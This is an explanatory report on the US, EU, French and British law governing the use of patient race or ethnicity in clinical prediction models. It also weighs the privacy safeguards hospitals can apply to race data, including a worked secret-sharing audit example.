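No general federal law in the United States forbids hospitals from asking patients their race, and some states require them to. Using the answer in a prediction model is legally riskier, because the model may then recommend different care for two patients who differ only in race.

### The duty to check clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010, forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. This covers nearly every American hospital. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule on clinical tools, 45 CFR 92.210, which eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) sets out in three parts:

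- A hospital must not discriminate through its use of "patient care decision support tools".
- It has a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts to find the tools it uses that have inputs measuring race or another protected characteristic.
- For each tool it finds, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The definition covers anything that supports a clinical decision, from a neural network to a paper flowchart. HHS's published explanation of the rule includes software that insurers use to approve treatment, but excludes billing or scheduling tools that do not affect care. Hospitals do not have to find every input that measures race indirectly, as a postal code might, or obtain the developer's training data. They also do not have to tell patients which tools they use, though HHS called doing so good practice.

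The duty to look for risky tools depends on their inputs, but a model that does not use race can still harm a racial group. The algorithm that predicted medical costs did not use race, so a hospital searching only for race terms would have missed it. It did use age and sex, so the rule, read literally, would require the hospital to list it and then reduce the risk of any discrimination from its use, including racial discrimination. On this reading, the rule covers most clinical models, since nearly all of them use age.

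The rule does not ban race as an input. HHS gave the old kidney equation as an example of discrimination, because Black patients had to have more advanced kidney failure than others to receive the same care. It also wrote that hospitals may use tools that address health disparities, as long as this is not prohibited discrimination.

This guidance doesn't settle the hardest cases, because a race term that raises one group's predictions usually lowers another's. Including race in the breast cancer calculator makes Black women more likely to be offered extra imaging and Asian women less likely. If a lower prediction alone counted as discrimination, hardly any race term would be lawful. If accuracy is a defence, it is a fairly strong one for the breast cancer calculator and a weaker one for the old kidney equation, which overestimated kidney function more for Black patients than for other patients.

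### What has changed since 2025

Hospitals had to comply with the duties to find tools and reduce risk by 1 May 2025. Before that date, the American College of Radiology warned that HHS had removed guidance from its website and reorganised its staff, leaving its enforcement plans unclear. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the wider regulation on gender identity. An HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other parts, including the rule on clinical tools, remain in force.

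A larger change came in July 2026, when HHS amended its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids racial discrimination in federally funded programmes and underlies Section 1557. The regulations had prohibited both intentionally treating people differently by race (disparate treatment) and harming one racial group more than others through a policy that does not mention race (disparate impact). HHS removed the prohibition on disparate impact, as the Department of Justice (2025) had done in its own regulations the previous December. HHS argued that the old provisions went beyond the statute and encouraged institutions to make decisions by race to avoid trouble with regulators.

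The health law professor Rosenbaum (2026) disputes this reading of the statute in *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI*. Title VI bans "discrimination" without limiting the word to intentional acts, and immediately after Congress passed it, officials wrote regulations that also covered harmful effects. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, however, only the government has been able to enforce the ban on disparate impact under Title VI. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), patients with such claims now have effectively no recourse under that law.

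Whether Section 1557 still covers disparate impact is unsettled. LeadingAge describes the July change as limited to Title VI, and Rosenbaum considers disparate impact a core feature of Section 1557. The Supreme Court could have decided the question in a case about an insurer that made people with HIV get their drugs by mail. CHLPI (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, explains that the case was dismissed without a ruling on the question.

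The change affects race-aware and race-blind models differently. A patient can challenge a race-aware model as disparate treatment because it uses race deliberately. If a race-blind model underestimates Black women's risk, as in the breast cancer study, the natural challenge is disparate impact. A cautious hospital lawyer therefore has a reason to prefer the race-blind model even if it is less accurate.

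A fairness audit carries less legal risk than using race as a model input, because an audit does not change any patient's care. It may still produce evidence against a hospital, since HHS says it will consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when judging whether discrimination was intentional. A hospital that finds a large error and ignores it could be worse off legally than one that never did an audit, which gives hospitals a perverse incentive not to audit.

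Courts have not settled whether better accuracy justifies using race in a clinical model. During the COVID-19 pandemic, New York's guidance for allocating scarce drugs counted being non-White or Hispanic as a risk factor. Federal courts dismissed challenges to this guidance because the plaintiffs had not shown that it harmed them, so they never decided whether it was lawful. HHS (2026) found in September that Duke University's medical school admissions had violated both Title VI and Section 1557. The finding shows that the department now uses Section 1557 against race-conscious selection, although the case did not concern prediction models. Models used to ration treatment resemble admissions more closely than do models used to help one patient decide on a biopsy.

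### When the GUIDE accepts race as an input

The law gives developers little help in deciding whether a particular model should use race. The most detailed professional advice is *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, by Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues. Their expert panel met five times between November 2020 and November 2021 and voted anonymously on each proposed item of guidance. It approved 31 items, each with the support of at least 75% of those voting.

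The panel divided decisions into the polar and non-polar kinds described in the section on theory. In a non-polar decision, such as whether to have a prostate biopsy, the patient mainly wants an accurate prediction. The GUIDE accepts race in such a model only if its effect meets three conditions:

- It is independent of other facts that a doctor could find out.
- It is statistically robust.
- It is large enough to change the decision for some patients.

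UTICalc, a calculator for urinary infections, fails the test because replacing race with two questions about the child's history did not reduce its accuracy. The breast cancer calculator meets the last two conditions, but better data on the causes of risk might make race unnecessary there too.

The last condition is easy to meet, because almost any race term changes someone's recommendation. For statins, including race changed about 2% of recommendations, with very little benefit. Ladin and colleagues acknowledge such findings and write that a race-blind model may often be preferable even when race improves accuracy. The GUIDE therefore permits race in these models without requiring it, and developers have to judge how much benefit is enough to justify including it.

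In a polar decision, such as who gets a scarce drug, the GUIDE makes reducing disparities the main reason for including race. Ladin and colleagues illustrate the possible effect with a model that predicts diabetes, built on data from more than a million people with raised blood sugar. Black patients had about a 35% higher risk than White patients. If a health system offered a lifestyle programme to the quarter of patients at highest risk, Black patients would receive 51% of the places if the model included race and 31% if it did not.

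The old kidney equation would fail this test, which is also the part of the GUIDE most open to legal challenge. In July 2026, HHS removed Title VI provisions including one that let institutions give special consideration to race to reach groups they served inadequately. The Section 1557 regulations still let hospitals take "nondiscriminatory steps" to overcome past barriers, but a rule adopted specifically to shift treatment towards one racial group may not qualify.

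Under other items, developers should report accuracy for each racial group and check for label bias, whether or not the model uses race. If it does, they should explain why, and clinicians or health systems should tell patients. To judge whether label bias is a plausible explanation for a difference in recorded risk, the panel considers the direction of the bias. Doctors tend to underdiagnose disadvantaged patients, which would make the recorded risk of diabetes among Black patients too low, so it cannot explain why their recorded risk is higher than White patients'. In the Boston study of emergency admissions, however, Black patients had the lower recorded rate, which unequal care could explain.

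The GUIDE recommends that audits compare AUC and calibration across groups instead of false-negative rates, which usually differ between groups even when the predicted risks are exactly right.

The panel finished voting before most of the legal changes described above, and Ladin and colleagues warn that its conclusions reflect American conditions. The panel's agreement is evidence that people with different views can accept the same procedure, but nobody has tested whether models built this way improve patients' health.

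### American categories and mandates

The GUIDE also recommends that hospitals define race the same way as the data used to build the model. In the United States, this usually means the federal standard, which the government adopted in 1977 and revised in 1997 to let people choose more than one race. A revision in March 2024 merged the questions on race and Hispanic ethnicity and added a category for Middle Eastern and North African people, whom the old standard counted as White.

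Federal agencies originally had until March 2029 to adopt the new categories. In September 2025 the White House budget office gave them another six months, and later that year officials said they were reviewing the revision itself. Hospitals therefore have to choose between the old and new categories without knowing which the government will keep.

The change also creates a problem for race-aware models, because a model trained on the 1997 categories has no weight for a patient who ticks "Middle Eastern or North African". The software could treat the patient as White, which would match the training data, or give no prediction. A hospital could avoid this problem by storing the patient's detailed answer and converting it into the categories each model uses.

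State laws differ over what happens when a patient declines to give their race or ethnicity. A 2021 Connecticut law requires many health care providers to collect self-reported race and ethnicity but lets patients refuse. Texas also requires hospitals to ask, but if a patient declines, staff must use their best judgement to choose a category. The Texas rule leaves fewer blanks, but analysts cannot distinguish the staff's guesses from patients' answers. Blanks are better for an audit because analysts can see how many answers are missing.

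### The census and employers' reports

Two proposals from 2026 would stop the collection of some national data on race. On 10 September, the Census Bureau proposed a rule that would bar questions about race and ethnicity from the 2030 census and all later ones. On 21 July, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, voted 2–1 to advance a rule that would end employers' reports on the race and sex of about 50 million workers. *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) describes both proposals and a critique of them by Paul Starr, co-editor of *The American Prospect*.

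On health, Starr argues that death and birth rates require a count of the population. Suppose death certificates record 1,000 deaths among the 100,000 members of a racial group in a state, so the death rate is 1%. Analysts who have only an old count of 80,000 will calculate a rate of 1.25% and may report a health crisis that does not exist. If the group has shrunk since the last count, using the old count could hide a real crisis.

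The American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual sample survey, could fill part of the gap, since the proposal would not stop the bureau from asking about race in it. But statisticians use the census to check and adjust such samples, as Terri Ann Lowenthal, a former staff director of the House committee that oversees the census, told Axios. The last full count by race would be from 2020, so errors in the adjustment could grow as the population changes.

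The loss would matter less for fairness audits inside hospitals, because an audit covers only a hospital's own patients and does not depend on how many people of each race live nearby. The census matters more for finding groups that rarely reach a hospital. Its tables are also used to impute race without asking patients, so imputed race would become less accurate.

Employers' reports are less relevant to clinical models. They show the jobs held by people of different races, which could help researchers study exposure to dust or chemicals and how much of the racial gap in lung function comes from harmful work. But the reports do not measure exposure, so a study of workers' lungs would be more informative.

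The administration calls racial categories arbitrary and cites the Supreme Court's decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard. Starr replies that the government is requiring colleges to report the race of their applicants and students. This inconsistency undermines the claim that the government has no use for the categories, though it does not prove that they are sound. Both proposals were still unfinished in November. Starr thinks the new Democratic Congress could reverse the changes but doubts that it will make this a priority.

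### European data protection and the AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, puts data on racial or ethnic origin in a special category, together with data on health, religion and political opinions. Article 9 forbids organisations to process such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care, research with safeguards, or a substantial public interest set out in law. These data have extra protection because their misuse can threaten a person's fundamental rights, as happened with Dutch population records during the German occupation.

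The GDPR allows hospitals to record ethnicity, but each hospital must identify an exception under Article 9 and a legal basis for the particular use, and national laws can add further conditions. Guessing ethnicity from names does not avoid these requirements, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic can also fall within Article 9.

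The AI Act of 2024 added a specific permission for finding and correcting bias. In its original form, Article 10(5) let developers of high-risk AI systems process special-category data when this was strictly necessary for that purpose. High-risk systems include much medical-device software and tools that prioritise emergency patients. Developers had to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
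- They limit reuse of the data and protect it with up-to-date methods, such as replacing names with codes.
- They restrict access to authorised people and document it.
- They do not pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
- They delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- They record why they needed the data and why nothing else would do.

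Amendments agreed in 2026, known as the digital omnibus on AI, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and widened it. It now also covers hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as developers and users of other AI systems. The European Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity for some of these uses, but Parliament and the member states insisted on strict necessity. The amendments also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

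The wider permission helps hospitals that want to audit a model they bought, because the original text did not clearly allow this. A hospital in Rotterdam that has never recorded ethnicity would still have to ask its patients to get the data, and Article 4a does not require it to ask. The ban on sharing also conflicts with the need to pool records on small groups, though hospitals could each audit their own patients and share only the totals.

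The permission does not settle whether a model may use ethnicity to predict an individual patient's risk, because finding bias and routinely using ethnicity in care are different purposes. A model that used ethnicity this way would need another exception in the GDPR, probably the one for medical care. It would also have to comply with the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, which forbids less favourable treatment on grounds of racial or ethnic origin in health care. Developers could argue that a more accurate prediction does not treat anyone less favourably, but this is harder to argue when the prediction is used to allocate a scarce treatment.

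### France and Britain

France and the Netherlands both restrict the collection of data on race or ethnicity but allow exceptions, so the GUIDE oversimplifies when it lists them as countries with laws against collecting it. France's restrictions are unusually strong. In 2007 its Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity could use objective facts such as a person's name, geographic origin or former nationality, but could not be based on race or ethnic origin. Unlawfully collecting data on race or ethnicity can lead to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine.

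French researchers mostly use country of birth and nationality instead, including those of a person's parents. This identifies immigrants and their children but usually misses later generations. It also misses Black citizens from France's overseas territories who were born French to French parents. An audit using these data could show that a model performs badly for people born in Senegal, but not whether it performs badly for Black patients in general.

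French medicine has nevertheless used origin to make clinical decisions. For more than 20 years, hospitals in mainland France chose which newborns to screen for sickle-cell disease partly by where their parents' families came from. They missed some affected babies, and the restrictions on racial statistics made the results harder to check. Since November 2024, France has screened every newborn.

The British census has asked about ethnicity since 1991, and hospitals in England have had to record it for inpatients since 1995. British data-protection law treats ethnicity as special category data but makes an exception for monitoring equality. That exception does not cover decisions about a particular person, and individuals can object in writing to the use of their data.

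Under this exception, a hospital can use ethnicity to check whether QRISK underestimates heart risk among Bangladeshi patients. A doctor who enters a patient's ethnicity in QRISK must rely on the separate exception for medical care. British law therefore lets hospitals collect ethnicity data for audits without first deciding whether models should use it. But the law does not guarantee good data, and many English emergency records still lack a usable entry for ethnicity.

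### What each safeguard costs

A hospital that records race can limit who sees the data and for how long. Most of these limits protect patients against curious staff, careless researchers or thieves, but few help when a government with legal authority demands the data.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Against a lawful demand |
|---|---|---|
| Store race apart from the clinical record | Linking the records for each audit takes work and can introduce errors | Fails, because the hospital can join the records again |
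| Hide race from treating staff | Staff cannot correct wrong entries or use race-aware calculators without special access | Fails |
| Let a trusted third party run audits | Fees, and another organisation that thieves can attack | Fails if the government can compel the third party |
| Compute on encrypted data | Specialist software, and errors in single records are hard to correct | Fails if the government can compel everyone who holds part of the data |
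| Limit the purposes for which staff may use the data | New research needs fresh approval | Fails if a law or court order overrides the limit |
| Delete the data after a fixed period | Later audits lose old cases | Works for data already deleted, including backups |
| Let patients decline | Fewer answers, and possible bias | Works for answers never given, though other records may reveal race |

Secret sharing, a form of encrypted computation, is one way to try to protect patients' answers about race and ethnicity. A computer at registration converts each answer to 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. It then splits that number into two random-looking parts, neither of which reveals anything alone. It gives one part to the hospital and the other to an independent auditor, and keeps no copy.

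Suppose that three patients die, two of whom belong to the group, and that the computer counts in a cycle of 100, so that 101 becomes 1. It splits the numbers as follows:

| Patient | In the group? | Hospital's part | Auditor's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| B | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Total | 2 | 124, or 24 | 178, or 78 |

The hospital and the auditor exchange only their totals. Adding 24 and 78 gives 102, and dropping the hundred leaves 2, the number of deaths in the group. They can calculate expected deaths the same way, multiplying each part by the patient's predicted risk before adding. The ratio of observed to expected deaths is then exact, although neither has seen any patient's race. In 2018, Kilbertus and colleagues showed that related methods could also train a fair model without revealing sensitive attributes.

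The method suits routine audits better than repairing past harm. The American transplant programme had to find individual Black patients and search their old blood tests. With this method, that would have required rejoining the parts. A court with power over both the hospital and the auditor could also order them to rejoin the parts. Placing the auditor in another country would make this harder, but could breach rules on sending health data abroad.

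Published results can be used to harm a group, as the US Army's use of census counts against Japanese Americans showed, and even perfect encryption of the underlying records does not prevent this. Hospitals can withhold small counts and figures for small areas, but this removes information about the smallest groups.

Deletion protects patients more reliably, but it severely limits audits. The intensive-care unit in the earlier example sees 10 deaths a year in a small group. If it deletes each patient's race after two years, an audit will include only 20 deaths and have a margin of error of about 44%. The hospital could instead keep running totals of observed and expected deaths for each group and delete the individual entries. After ten years, this would reduce the margin to about 20% for a model that had been in use the whole time. But the hospital could not use the totals to test a new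 model on old patients or to find the people an old model had harmed.

Letting patients decline to give their race or ethnicity reduces precision only modestly if refusals are unrelated to illness. If 20% of a group declines, the margin of error for that group grows by about 12%. Bias is the greater danger, because the people with most reason to fear disclosure may also receive the worst care. Hospitals should therefore report the share of missing answers in every audit and compare death rates between patients who answered and those who did not.

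In the United States, the federal health privacy rule, HIPAA, lets hospitals disclose patient records when another law or a court order requires it. Research data can have stronger protection. Certificates of Confidentiality, which the National Institutes of Health issues automatically for the sensitive research it funds, generally forbid researchers to hand over identifiable data in legal proceedings without the participant's consent. The certificates still allow some disclosures, including those that other laws require, and Congress could repeal the protection, as it did temporarily with the confidentiality of the census in 1942.
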